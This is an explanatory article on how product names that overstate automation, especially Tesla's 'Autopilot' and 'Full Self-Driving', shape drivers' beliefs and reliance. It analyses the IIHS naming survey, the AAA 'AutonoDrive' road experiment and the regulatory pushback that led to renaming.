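# Product names that overstate what AI can do: effects on user reliance and the regulatory response

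## What makes a product name inflate capability?

A product name inflates capability when it leads ordinary users to overestimate what the product can do or underestimate how much supervision it needs. The best-known example is "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, a software package that the carmaker Tesla offers to US customers. After the driver sets a destination, the software steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns along the route. The driver must watch the road throughout and step in when the software makes a mistake. On its US product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla writes that the car will be able to "drive itself almost anywhere under your active supervision", but that none of the features make it fully autonomous or replace the driver. To start the system, the driver taps a button labeled "Start Self-Driving".

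Advertising can emphasize one half of that description and play down the other. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026), Tesla describes a 93-year-old woman who now travels to appointments on her own and can visit a son 400 miles away. Tesla adds in a footnote that the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over at any time. Brian White, a trial lawyer who handles crash cases, told Osmonbekov (*Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, 2026) that the older people with most to gain from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. White has a professional interest in such lawsuits, but the difficulty is real, because the slow reactions that give someone a reason to want a self-driving car also make them worse at supervising this one.

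Similar names are common outside the car industry. Software companies sell chatbots with "reasoning" modes, as well as "agents" that carry out tasks for users. Buyers have to guess from these words how much checking the work will need.

### Ability, supervision and future updates

Whether a name inflates a product's capability depends on what an ordinary user takes it to mean. A company can therefore inflate capability without meaning to, and a name that specialists understand correctly may still mislead other people. For example, a car buyer may not know, as airline pilots do, that an aircraft's autopilot needs watching. The judgment also depends on what the particular product can do at the time. "Self-driving" accurately describes a taxi that operates without a driver, but it would overstate the capability of a car that needs a driver to supervise it.

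A buyer can infer from a product's name what the product can do, how much supervision it needs, and what it will do after future updates. The name "Full Self-Driving" differs in accuracy on each of these points.

The name "Full Self-Driving" is fairly close to what the package can do. It works on city streets and highways, including at roundabouts and intersections. Tesla says that version 15, which reached early users in November 2026, cut critical interventions by drivers 25-fold, although Nedelea noted in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company gave no baseline for the figure. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* reported in August 2026 that some owners use the software for nearly all their driving. That percentage measures how often owners choose to use the software, not how many trips the car finished without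 help.

The name "Full Self-Driving" can badly mislead drivers about supervision. In the owner's manual, under *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla warns that the system "requires a fully attentive driver who is ready to take immediate action". It lists construction zones, complex intersections and narrow roads with oncoming cars as places where the driver may have to intervene. Even a highly capable system needs this supervision. If a hypothetical car made one dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles, an owner who drove 12,000 miles a year would encounter two or three of them annually. The car would seem to drive itself almost every day, but it would never be safe for the owner to read a book behind the wheel.

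Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" now includes the word "Supervised" in brackets, which a defender of the name could argue addresses this point. InsideEVs, an electric-car news site, judged the change about as clear as Tesla could make it while keeping the words "Full Self-Driving". In *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*, a writer for the same site mentioned how many people still talk casually about "self-driving Teslas". This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how much weight buyers give to the bracketed word.

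A claim about future updates is harder for a buyer to check, because it can't be tested in the showroom. Tesla used to sell the package as "Full Self-Driving Capability", which a customer could easily take to mean that the car already had the necessary equipment and was only waiting for software. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, encouraged that reading. In 2019 he forecast that within roughly a year no human would need to be behind the wheel, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. In April 2026 he acknowledged that millions of cars have computers and cameras that cannot support unsupervised driving, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Tesla had installed that equipment, known as Hardware 3, from early 2019 through early 2023, and many owners had paid thousands of dollars for autonomous driving.

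Even the scope of the old promise is unclear. Not a Tesla App, in *Tesla Updates FSD Package, Can Now Only Buy FSD Supervised*, could not determine whether people who bought "Capability" would receive an unsupervised version once one became available. Buyers lose money if such a forecast fails, but a wrong belief about whether the car needs supervision affects safety from the first drive.

### Where Level 2 stops

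SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The boundary that matters most for product names lies between Level 2 and Level 3. According to *Self-driving Vehicles*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a Level 2 car controls speed and steering together while the driver stays fully alert, monitors the surroundings and remains ready to take over. Level 2 is driver assistance, and FSD is a Level 2 system.

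Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving, which means the system does all the driving while it is engaged, in some or all conditions. At Level 3, the car monitors its surroundings, for example in a highway traffic jam, and alerts the driver when it needs to hand back control. If a Level 4 car meets conditions it cannot handle, it pulls over and stops without human help. A Level 5 car can drive in all conditions. The EPA writes that a Level 3 driver "still needs to be paying attention", which is stricter than SAE's definition. SAE requires the driver to be ready to take over when asked, but not to watch the road.

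Buyers are seldom familiar with the SAE levels of driving automation, which describe how driving is divided between person and machine and are a poor guide to capability. A system that can drive throughout a city can be classed as Level 2 because its maker leaves the monitoring to the driver, while a Level 3 system may work only in slow traffic.

### Reliance, trust and mental models

Supervision means watching a system closely enough to notice and correct its errors in time. Research on why people fail at it uses a few terms that apply to chatbots as well as cars.

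| Term | Meaning | In a car | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Letting a system's action or answer stand without doing or checking the task oneself | A driver lets the car change lanes without looking in the mirror | A worker forwards a summary of a contract without reading the contract |
| Over-reliance | Reliance greater than the system's actual reliability justifies | The driver does the same in a construction zone, where the software may need help | The worker does the same with a blurred scan that the chatbot often misreads |
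| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand | A driver expects little trouble on a clear highway and prepares to brake near roadworks | A user accepts a reworded paragraph but looks up the legal citations |
| Mental model | A user's working picture of what a system does, how it does it and where it fails | A driver thinks the car sees as people do, and expects it to follow a police officer's hand signals | A user thinks the chatbot copies answers from a database, and expects each one to have a source |

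Reliance isn't inherently a problem, since people buy automation in order to rely on it. A driver using a Level 2 system may let the car steer but must still watch the road. A driver's reliance can also differ from their trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behavior. For example, a driver may tell a researcher that the car is unreliable and then look at a phone anyway.

A product's name first affects users' mental model of it, because many users see the name before they use the product. In *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025), a study with 106 child participants, some children argued that AI must be able to reason because it is artificial *intelligence*. Others argued from performance. One fourth-grader had seen AI do calculus, and another had seen it solve hard puzzles. Because these are the children's own explanations, they show that some people treat a label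 as evidence, but not how much the word contributed to the belief.

### From "wishful mnemonics" to "autonowashing"

Computer scientists complained about such labels long before anyone sold AI to the public. In April 1976, Drew McDermott published a critique of AI research in the *SIGART Newsletter*, a specialist bulletin. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, it dealt with three mistakes that researchers make, including the "wishful mnemonic". A mnemonic here is a label that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for. McDermott objected to labels such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He argued that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what still needs to be proved, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself".

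McDermott's remedy, reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), is for the researcher to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes it understands something. Readers can test a product name the same way by setting the name aside, listing what the product does and what the user must do, and comparing that list with what the name suggested.

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the habit of describing AI in words for human abilities still widespread decades later. Mitchell considered the defence that experts use these words only as shorthand. Scientists at IBM, for example, know that Watson, the company's question-answering system, does not read as a person does. Mitchell replied that the shorthand can still mislead the public and the journalists who report on the work, and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own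 systems. Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure, so a high score makes it sound as if the system has the skill.

The two audiences can understand the word "predict" very differently. It seems natural that a human must understand something to predict it. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-AI researchers talk to the news media, notes that researchers disagree about whether the same is true of a language model. A technical term can therefore imply a claim about thinking that the people who use it never intended.

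Car makers present automation to paying customers. In *Autonowashing* (2020), Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with machines, proposed the title word for "the gap in the presentation of automation and the actual system capabilities". Dixon modelled it on "greenwashing", which means making a company look kinder to the environment than it is. The term covers advertisements and press coverage as well as product names, but only for vehicles.

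One of Dixon's examples is an advertisement rather than a product name. In 2016 Mercedes-Benz advertised its E-Class with the question "Is the world truly ready for a vehicle that can drive itself?" and withdrew the campaign after consumers complained, as Dixon recalled in TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in ‘self-driving’ cars* (2020). Dixon said in the same interview that the SAE levels are "not really designed to be consumer-facing", so buyers have little to check a manufacturer's wording against. Dixon says trust goes wrong when drivers wrongly think they understand the vehicle, and also holds that marketing descriptions affect how people use the car. This last claim is about behaviour, so it needs stronger evidence than the existence of a gap between marketing and capability.

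### Tesla's names, and what its cars may do alone

Tesla has changed its wording often, and by October 2026 the name depended on where the customer lived.

- 2014, United States: "Autopilot". Industry experts were already complaining that the technology fell short of its promise, according to TNW.
- 2016, United States: "Autopilot 2.0" for cars with new hardware, which at launch had fewer features than the cars they replaced, as the Wikipedia article *Tesla Autopilot* notes. Tesla also introduced "Enhanced Autopilot", a name for planned features, and "Full Self-Driving Capability".
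- 2020, United States: "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", for a test version that could drive on city streets.
- 2024, United States: "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a change that followed an accusation by California regulators that Tesla was misleading customers.
- By mid-2026, Netherlands and New Zealand: the same name. Tesla's Dutch-market manual used it in June, and on its New Zealand product page the company still referred to an "Autopilot package" as well.
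- October 2026, Europe: "Tesla Assisted Driving", after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading. In the United States the company went on selling "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for $99 a month, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

As of December 2026, Tesla offers no unsupervised mode for customers' own cars, and the person in the driver's seat remains legally in control. On 21 October, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the target for unsupervised driving in these cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Even then, owners would have to add their cars to Robotaxi, Tesla's taxi fleet, and the cars would drive alone only where that service already operates. Its service areas mostly cover small parts of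 a few cities. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Robotaxi cars still carry a safety driver. California requires companies to hand over data once they go beyond Level 2, which Tesla has been unwilling to do.

The exception is the Cybercab, a two-seat car that normally has no steering wheel or pedals. In November 2026 Tesla opened orders to invited private buyers at $29,990, with deliveries due to start in Austin in December, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. Buyers must also pay $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription", and the car drives itself only within limited service areas in Texas and Florida. The word "autonomy" fits what the car does inside those areas, but owners will need another car to travel outside them.

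## Do names change what drivers think a car can do?

A name alone can change what drivers believe about a car, at least when they know little else about the system. The best evidence comes from *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers. The survey tested how the public interpreted five real product names. Drivers who heard "Autopilot" were the most likely to think they could safely take their hands off the wheel, look at their phones or sleep. Tesla objected, with some justification, that the survey provided no information about its customers.

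### The IIHS survey

Interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers in October and November 2018. They asked about five names then on the US market: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, used by both Audi and Acura. All five were Level 2 systems, which require the driver to stay attentive. Each respondent heard two of the names, picked at random, and said whether various behaviors would be safe while that system was operating. The interviewers did not mention the car brand or describe the system, according to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019).

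Because chance decided who heard which name, the groups should have been much alike in age, caution and knowledge of cars, so the name is the most likely cause of any large gap between their answers. If Tesla owners had rated Autopilot and BMW owners had rated Driving Assistant Plus, a difference might have shown only that different people buy the two cars.

Teoh's 2019 slides, *Driving Automation Research Program*, contain the complete results. Between 800 and 805 people judged each name, and the figures are the percentages who thought each behavior was safe.

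| Behavior | Autopilot | ProPilot Assist | Super Cruise | Driving Assistant Plus | Traffic Jam Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting to a passenger | 68% | 60% | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Changing the stereo settings | 58% | 55% | 54% | 54% | 50% |
| Keeping a foot away from the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Driving hands-off | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Watching the scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
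| Phone calls | 34% | 26% | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| Sending text messages | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Reading (book, magazine or newspaper) | 8% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Watching videos on a phone or other device | 8% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Working on a laptop or tablet | 7% | 4% | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Napping | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The widest gaps are in the row for hands-off driving, where Autopilot scored 48%, ProPilot Assist 33% and Traffic Jam Assist only 21%. A short calculation shows how much of the gap between the top two names could be luck. Since each driver judged two names out of five, about 802 people judged each name (2,005 × 2 ÷ 5). The standard error of the 15-point gap, which measures how far the chance selection of respondents might have shifted it, is

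√(0.48 × 0.52 / 802 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 802) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

Two standard errors in each direction give a rough 95% interval of about 10 to 20 points. This ignores survey weighting, which adjusts a sample to match the population and usually widens the interval. It also treats the two groups as separate people, although about 200 respondents would have judged both names. Neither simplification is likely to account for a gap this large.

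The differences in the bottom rows could more easily be due to chance, because the numbers are small. Six percent of the Autopilot group, or about 48 people, thought napping would be safe, compared with about 24 people for each of the other names. The same calculation puts that gap at roughly 1 to 5 points. Few people believed this under any name, but a driver who acted on it would be in far more danger than one who let go of the wheel on an empty highway. Consumer Watchdog, a US advocacy group, quoted a statement in the paper that "many" of the differences between names were statistically significant, which implies that some were not.

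The paper states that Autopilot ranked first for every behavior, but in the rounded figures it ties with Super Cruise for keeping feet off the pedals.

The percentages themselves are harder to interpret than the differences between names. Only 60% to 68% of respondents thought it safe to talk with a passenger, which people do all the time in cars with no automation. Many respondents were evidently cautious about doing anything besides driving, or took "safe" to mean free of any risk. The survey is therefore much better evidence that the word "Autopilot" changed people's answers than of how many people held a false belief, and it does not show that 48% of American drivers trusted a Tesla to steer itself.

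Names can also lead people to expect too little. Super Cruise was then the only one of the five systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel when conditions were right. It used a camera to check that drivers were looking ahead, while the other four gave a warning if they did not detect hands on the wheel. Yet only 27% of respondents thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise. Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot’s capabilities; Tesla disagrees* noted that Super Cruise and Autopilot did essentially the same things but that Tesla's system arguably sounded more capable. A respondent judging by name alone would therefore have wrongly ranked Autopilot above Super Cruise for hands-off driving.

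### What "Cruise" and "Assist" suggest

An earlier online survey, *What's in a Name* (Abraham et al., 2017), measured how much automation people expected from driver assistance features based on their names. People expected less automation from systems with "Cruise" in the name.

Teoh's table suggests a possible reason. For both Super Cruise and Driving Assistant Plus, 27% thought they could take their hands off the wheel, but 37% thought they could move their foot away from the pedals with Super Cruise, compared with 25% for Driving Assistant Plus. Most drivers know that cruise control holds the car's speed while they steer, and they may have assumed that Super Cruise was a better version of the same thing. If so, the name gave them a fairly detailed but outdated mental model of the product.

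Abraham and colleagues found that "Assist" seemed to cause a different problem, leaving people unsure whether the system was helping the driver or the driver was helping the system. The IIHS results give limited support for using this modest-sounding word to fix an inflated name. "Traffic Jam Assist" had the lowest score for hands-off driving, at 21%, but "ProPilot Assist" had the second highest, at 33%. "Traffic Jam" describes when to use the system, while "ProPilot" contains the same "pilot" as Tesla's "Autopilot". Since the names differ in several words, the survey can't isolate the effect of any one word. The same uncertainty applies to "Tesla Assisted Driving", the company's new name in Europe. It sounds clearer than "Autopilot", but whether drivers understand it better still needs testing.

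For *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, Nees (2018) asked an online sample of drivers to rate 13 common terms for vehicle automation on a scale from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). The drivers rated each term separately for steering, for accelerating and braking, and for monitoring.

Rating monitoring separately from the other two tasks suits Level 2 systems well, because monitoring is the only one they leave to the driver. A good name for such a system would score fairly high on the other two tasks and close to 1 on monitoring. A name that scored high on all three would lead drivers to think that the car was watching the road for them. In several cases the ratings did not match the term's technical definition, or what cars sold under it could do. Nees described the findings as exploratory,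 and they concern general terms more than brand names, but they suggest that the problem extends beyond Tesla to the industry's ordinary vocabulary.

### How far the survey results reach

The IIHS survey deliberately gave respondents only the name. This is the best way to find out what a name communicates, but it probably overstates the name's influence on car buyers, who may also talk to a salesperson, take a test drive, watch videos and see warnings on the screen. Teoh found that drivers would consult a variety of sources to learn how to use a Level 2 system, and concluded that a name alone cannot properly instruct them but is still "a piece of information". The 15-point gap is best taken as the effect of a name on people who have learned nothing else about the system yet, such as some drivers of rented or borrowed cars.

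A second complication is that "Autopilot" had been in the news for years by late 2018, both for Tesla's promises and for fatal crashes. Interviewers didn't tell respondents the brand, but respondents could still recognize it, and some may have answered from what they had heard about Teslas. It's hard to guess whether that raised or lowered the results, since the promises would have increased people's confidence and the crashes would have reduced it. The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* avoided this problem by using an invented name for a real Level 2 system.

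Respondents reported their beliefs, but nobody observed their driving. The paper acknowledged that perceptions do not predict behavior, as Sumagaysay (2019) reported in *Study*, but it argued that names still should not mislead drivers about correct use. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in an interview published by Claims Journal that names should make clear that these are "driver-assistance systems, not driver-replacement systems".

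### Tesla's objection that owners know better

Tesla's main reply, which is correct, was that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. Only 9% to 20% of respondents said they had crash-avoidance technology, Sumagaysay noted, and even fewer had driven a car that had a Level 2 system. An IIHS spokesman answered that the institute had wanted to know what the names suggest to the general public. Inexperienced respondents are suitable for that purpose, but their answers can't be used to estimate how many Tesla owners misunderstand their cars.

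Tesla also pointed to its guidance for owners, its in-car instructions, and a feature that locks inattentive drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a trip. These measures could well correct a false first impression, but whether they do is separate from whether the name creates one.

In 2016, after Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, objected to the name, Tesla hired the market research firm puls Marktforschung to survey 675 German owners. Korosec (2016), in *Tesla to Germany*, reported that 98% said they understood that the driver is expected to maintain control of the vehicle at all times. Taken at face value, that means about 14 of the owners surveyed did not understand this.

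The timing makes this result less impressive. The KBA had written to Tesla owners in October 2016 to tell them that Autopilot needed their full attention, and Tesla published the survey on November 10, so some owners may have been repeating what they had just read in a government letter. Tesla also had an obvious interest in the result, and it chose to ask about the rule, whereas IIHS had asked what was safe. Nearly every owner could know that the driver must stay in control, and many could still think that a few minutes without hands on the wheel would do no harm.

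People can misunderstand a system even when they use it regularly. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 42% of regular Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

### The comparison with aircraft

Tesla also mocked the survey, telling Digital Trends that if IIHS opposed the name "Autopilot", "presumably they are equally opposed to the name automobile". "Automobile" literally means something that moves by itself, yet nobody expects an ordinary car to drive itself, so Tesla has a fair point that a word's literal meaning proves little about what people believe. But that is a reason to ask people directly, as IIHS did. It asked which behaviors were safe while the system was operating, and people's answers differed depending on the system's name.

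A more serious defense of the name is that an aircraft's autopilot also needs supervision. It can hold a course and an altitude, but the pilots keep monitoring the flight and remain responsible for it. Tesla has argued that the name describes its product well because drivers must supervise the car in the same way. This argument works only if ordinary drivers understand the word as pilots do. Pilots learn about an autopilot's limits in training, whereas most drivers have only met the word in films and conversation. In everyday English, doing something "on autopilot" means doing it without paying attention, but Tesla needs drivers to understand that they must keep paying attention.

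The 48% figure is weaker evidence on this point than it looks. Pilots take their hands off the controls when the autopilot is flying, so a respondent who understood the word as pilots do might well have said that hands-off driving was safe. The rows about reading, watching videos and napping are a better test, because no one can do these things while supervising a car. Between 6% and 8% thought them safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% or 4% for the other names. On this evidence, the name roughly doubled the share of people who thought they could stop watching the road, but more than nine in ten still rejected the idea.

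Harkey pointed out in the IIHS release that Tesla's own manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature". Even a driver who knew all about aircraft and applied that knowledge to the car would have been wrong about whether to keep their hands on the wheel.

### Surveys since 2018

Later surveys with broader questions show that the confusion doesn't come from one company's choice of name. A majority of vehicle owners in a survey involving MIT researchers thought advanced driver assistance made their car a "fully automated self driving vehicle", according to Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2021). The survey covered vehicle owners in general, most of whom do not drive Teslas. Advertising, news coverage and casual talk about "self-driving" cars may all contribute, and changing one product's name would not remove those influences.

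In the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, a consumer survey of more than 8,000 people in the United States, nearly half of respondents called the name "Autopilot" misleading, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Tesla Stock Slips Another Day*. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025) reported that 48% of respondents to the same survey thought Full Self-Driving should be illegal, 35% thought it should be legal and the rest were unsure. Full Self-Driving made 35% of respondents less likely to buy a Tesla and 14% more likely. Rules requiring Tesla's advertisements to show proper use of both systems had 78% support.

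These figures measure disapproval rather than confusion. People who call a name misleading have usually noticed that the product does less than the name suggests, so the name probably hasn't misled them. Those who saw nothing wrong with "Autopilot" include both people who understood it correctly and people it had fooled, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

The answers about Full Self-Driving don't show what that name conveys either, because respondents first received a description of what the system does and how drivers are expected to use it. The IIHS figures can't show this, because "Full Self-Driving" is an explicit claim of what "Autopilot" only implies, and "(Supervised)" partly qualifies that claim. To measure the effect of "(Supervised)", researchers would need to follow IIHS's 2018 approach by giving one random group the name with that word and another the name without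 it, describing the system to neither, and asking both what they could safely do in the car.

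## Do names change how drivers behave?

Confident branding can make people rely more on a driver assistance system, but the published experiments do not show how much of this comes from the name. The best evidence is a road test in which 90 people drove the same car with the same assistance system. Those who had been taught about it under the name "AutonoDrive" kept their hands and feet away from the controls for longer than those who had been taught about it as "DriveAssist". The two groups also received different training, which may explain much of the difference.

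Surveys of product names, including the one in which "Autopilot" drew the riskiest answers, record only what people say would be safe. Researchers have to observe people driving to learn whether branding affects reliance.

### The AutonoDrive experiment

Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness, of the research company Westat, ran the experiment in 2019 for the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity. They recruited drivers aged 20 to 70 around Washington, D.C., who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. They all drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise. The researchers covered the Cadillac logos and never used the system's real name.

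The researchers divided the drivers at random into six groups of 15, keeping the mix of ages and sexes similar. Three groups learned about "DriveAssist" and three about "AutonoDrive". In each set of three, one group read a glossy booklet, one watched a video of about seven minutes, and one sat beside a researcher who demonstrated the system on a freeway.

The DriveAssist materials stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do. DriveAssist drivers read that the future of driving was "hands-free", while AutonoDrive drivers read that it was "self-driving". In the DriveAssist video, the driver rested her hands on her lap near the wheel. In the AutonoDrive video, she put them behind her head and smiled, and later used both hands to open a bottle of water. The AutonoDrive narrator sounded energetic until he reached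 the system's limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat voice. During the AutonoDrive demonstrations, the researcher vouched for the system and threw up his hands to show that he wasn't steering.

Singer and Jenness maintain that neither version omitted important safety information or presented anything false. That is generous to the AutonoDrive materials, since "self-driving" and "autonomous" are the wrong words for a Level 2 system. The DriveAssist materials also told drivers not to use a hand-held device, but the matching AutonoDrive passage did not.

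After the training, participants filled in a questionnaire and then drove about 31 miles on a quiet divided highway with a 60 mph limit. A researcher sat in the front passenger seat and asked them to use the system for as much of the route as they were comfortable with. Cameras filmed their hands and feet, and staff analyzed four two-minute stretches of the drive. They counted a driver's hands as "away" only if neither hand was touching the wheel or hovering within about three inches of it, ready to grab it.

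### Hands and feet

The AutonoDrive group was more relaxed from the start. The first stretch began within about a mile of where drivers first switched the system on. In the table, the p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if branding had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if that chance is below 0.05.

| Share of the time with | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist | p-value |
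|---|---|---|---|
| Both hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 81% | 61% | 0.028 |
| Both hands away from the wheel, all four stretches | 88% | 77% | 0.014 |
| Feet away from the pedals, all four stretches | 70% | 54% | 0.013 |

The difference between the groups shrank during the drive. Because the four stretches were equally long, the average for the last three follows from the figures above:

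- DriveAssist: (4 × 77 − 61) ÷ 3 ≈ 82%
- AutonoDrive: (4 × 88 − 81) ÷ 3 ≈ 90%

The gap fell from 20 percentage points in the first stretch to about 8 over the rest of the drive. It shrank because the DriveAssist drivers became less careful, not because the AutonoDrive drivers became more careful. Branding seems to have mattered most in the first few minutes, when drivers had little other information about the system.

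Other measures showed no clear effect. The difference for feet was not significant in the first stretch alone. Drivers in every group had the system on for 92% to 93% of the route, but this is weak evidence of their confidence because the researcher had asked them to use it. Average speeds were also nearly the same, at 58 to 60 mph.

The training format affected where drivers kept their feet more than the branding did. Drivers who saw the live demonstration kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read the booklet and 49% for those who watched the video. Yet drivers' stated beliefs about the system differed in few ways across the three formats. Watching someone else let go of the controls may strongly influence behavior, and a questionnaire can evidently fail to detect such an influence.

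None of these figures measures misuse. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable highways, so AutonoDrive drivers who did so were following the instructions, and DriveAssist drivers who held on were more careful than the system requires. Driving hands-free shows confidence in the car's steering, but whether it is dangerous depends on whether the driver is still watching the road. Singer and Jenness did not report where drivers looked. Long lapses would have been hard to detect anyway, because the car's camera triggers an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds.

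### Taking back control

The test closest to a real safety problem came near the far end of the route, where the stretch of road that supports Super Cruise ended. The system returned control to the driver without advance warning, flashing a red light on the steering wheel and beeping. The researchers hadn't told the drivers to expect this. They measured how long drivers took to grasp the wheel after the alert.

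Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average, but one took 12 seconds, long enough to travel a fifth of a mile at 60 mph. Singer and Jenness treated anything up to 4 seconds as acceptable because the road was fairly straight and had no hazard ahead. Fifteen drivers took longer than that, and branding had no significant effect on which drivers did so (p = 0.22).

This does not show that branding made no difference, because the test was too small to detect a modest one. It included 76 drivers, or about 38 for each name, and roughly 20% of them were slow. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is

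√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/38 + 1/38)) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

Only a difference of about twice that, or 18 points, would have stood out from chance. If confident branding raised the share of slow drivers from 15% to 25%, the experiment would probably have missed it, even though such an increase would matter a great deal on public roads.

The study may also understate the effect because the researchers excluded drivers whose hands were already on the wheel when the alert sounded. Judging by the hand-position figures, more of these well-prepared drivers were probably in the DriveAssist group.

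The gap between the groups looks larger among the slowest responses, with 23% of the AutonoDrive group taking more than 5 seconds, compared with 6% of the DriveAssist group. If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages represent roughly nine people and two people. The AAA Foundation's online summary presents these slow responses as a key finding and does not mention the non-significant result at 4 seconds. The full report gives no significance test for the 5-second comparison, and a different cutoff might have produced a larger or smaller gap. The figures justify repeating the experiment with more drivers, but they do not establish that the branding slowed anyone down.

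The researcher's presence makes the response times harder to interpret. Researchers often told slow drivers to take the wheel, which cut the longest times short. Some drivers may also have ignored the alert because the expert beside them did not seem worried. This could help explain why people who had seen the live demonstration were the least likely to respond within 4 seconds, a significant difference (p = 0.043). A member of the research team had already driven them, and they may have felt safe. A simpler explanation is that their feet, and perhaps their hands, were further from the controls.

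### Knowing the rule and misjudging the car

Before the drive, 88 of the 90 participants in the AutonoDrive experiment correctly chose the statement that, with a Level 2 system, they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to take over. In Tesla's 2016 survey, 98% of German owners similarly knew that the driver must stay in control. Such answers are weak evidence that a name does no harm, because the experiment's two groups knew the rule equally well but had different mental models of the car.

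The difference was clearest for collisions. The researchers described eight dangerous situations and asked whether the system would avoid a crash without any action from the driver. AutonoDrive drivers were significantly more confident in all eight. For example, 42% of them thought the system probably or definitely would respond if a car in the next lane started moving into theirs, compared with 4% of DriveAssist drivers. The training materials for both groups explained that the system did not watch for cars to the side.

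These beliefs matter even when a driver pays attention as required. The driver may see the other car drifting over, expect the system to respond, and brake too late.

On more routine tasks, such as steering through a tunnel or slowing for a toll booth, AutonoDrive drivers were significantly more confident in 7 of 18 situations. Singer and Jenness write that the other 11 showed the same pattern, but in five of those 11, including heavy rain and heavy snow, their percentages show that a slightly larger share of DriveAssist drivers expected the system to handle the situation.

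Among AutonoDrive drivers, 65% also said they would be more willing to eat while driving with the system than without it, compared with 27% of DriveAssist drivers. For hand-held phone calls, the figures were 45% and 13%, but the DriveAssist materials included an extra instruction about hand-held devices, which may partly explain that difference.

Driving the car did not correct these impressions. The share of DriveAssist drivers who thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27% before the drive to 62% afterwards, although the system could not be relied on to do this. The easy highway route had not tested this belief, and a smooth half-hour drive may simply have given people a good opinion of the car in general.

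After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The AutonoDrive group as a whole still overestimated the system more. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognize it as misleading. That is possible, but the group averages don't show whether the people who criticized the name also overestimated the system. Those people may have judged it fairly well, while the other 58% did most of the overestimating. Comparing these two subgroups would help to settle this.

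### Was it the name or the training?

The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, as Singer and Jenness acknowledge, because the name, wording, pictures, tone of voice and behavior of the demonstrator all changed together. In *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System in Relation to Branding and Training* (2024), a later journal article on the same drivers' expectations, Singer, Tefft, Benson and colleagues concluded that training which plays down a system's limitations can foster overconfidence. They did not attribute overconfidence to the name alone.

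Two more groups would separate the effect of the name from the effect of the materials. One would learn about "AutonoDrive" from the cautious materials, and the other would learn about "DriveAssist" from the enthusiastic ones. If drivers behaved according to the materials regardless of the name, the name would have little effect of its own. No one seems to have run a road experiment of this kind yet.

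The combined test is realistic for judging a company's marketing as a whole, since a carmaker that chooses an ambitious name will often make ambitious claims in its advertising too. It is less useful to a regulator who can change only the name. Renaming "Full Self-Driving" as "Tesla Assisted Driving", for example, does not change the videos, the sales staff or the chief executive's forecasts, so a new name alone is unlikely to change hands-on driving by the full 20 percentage points.

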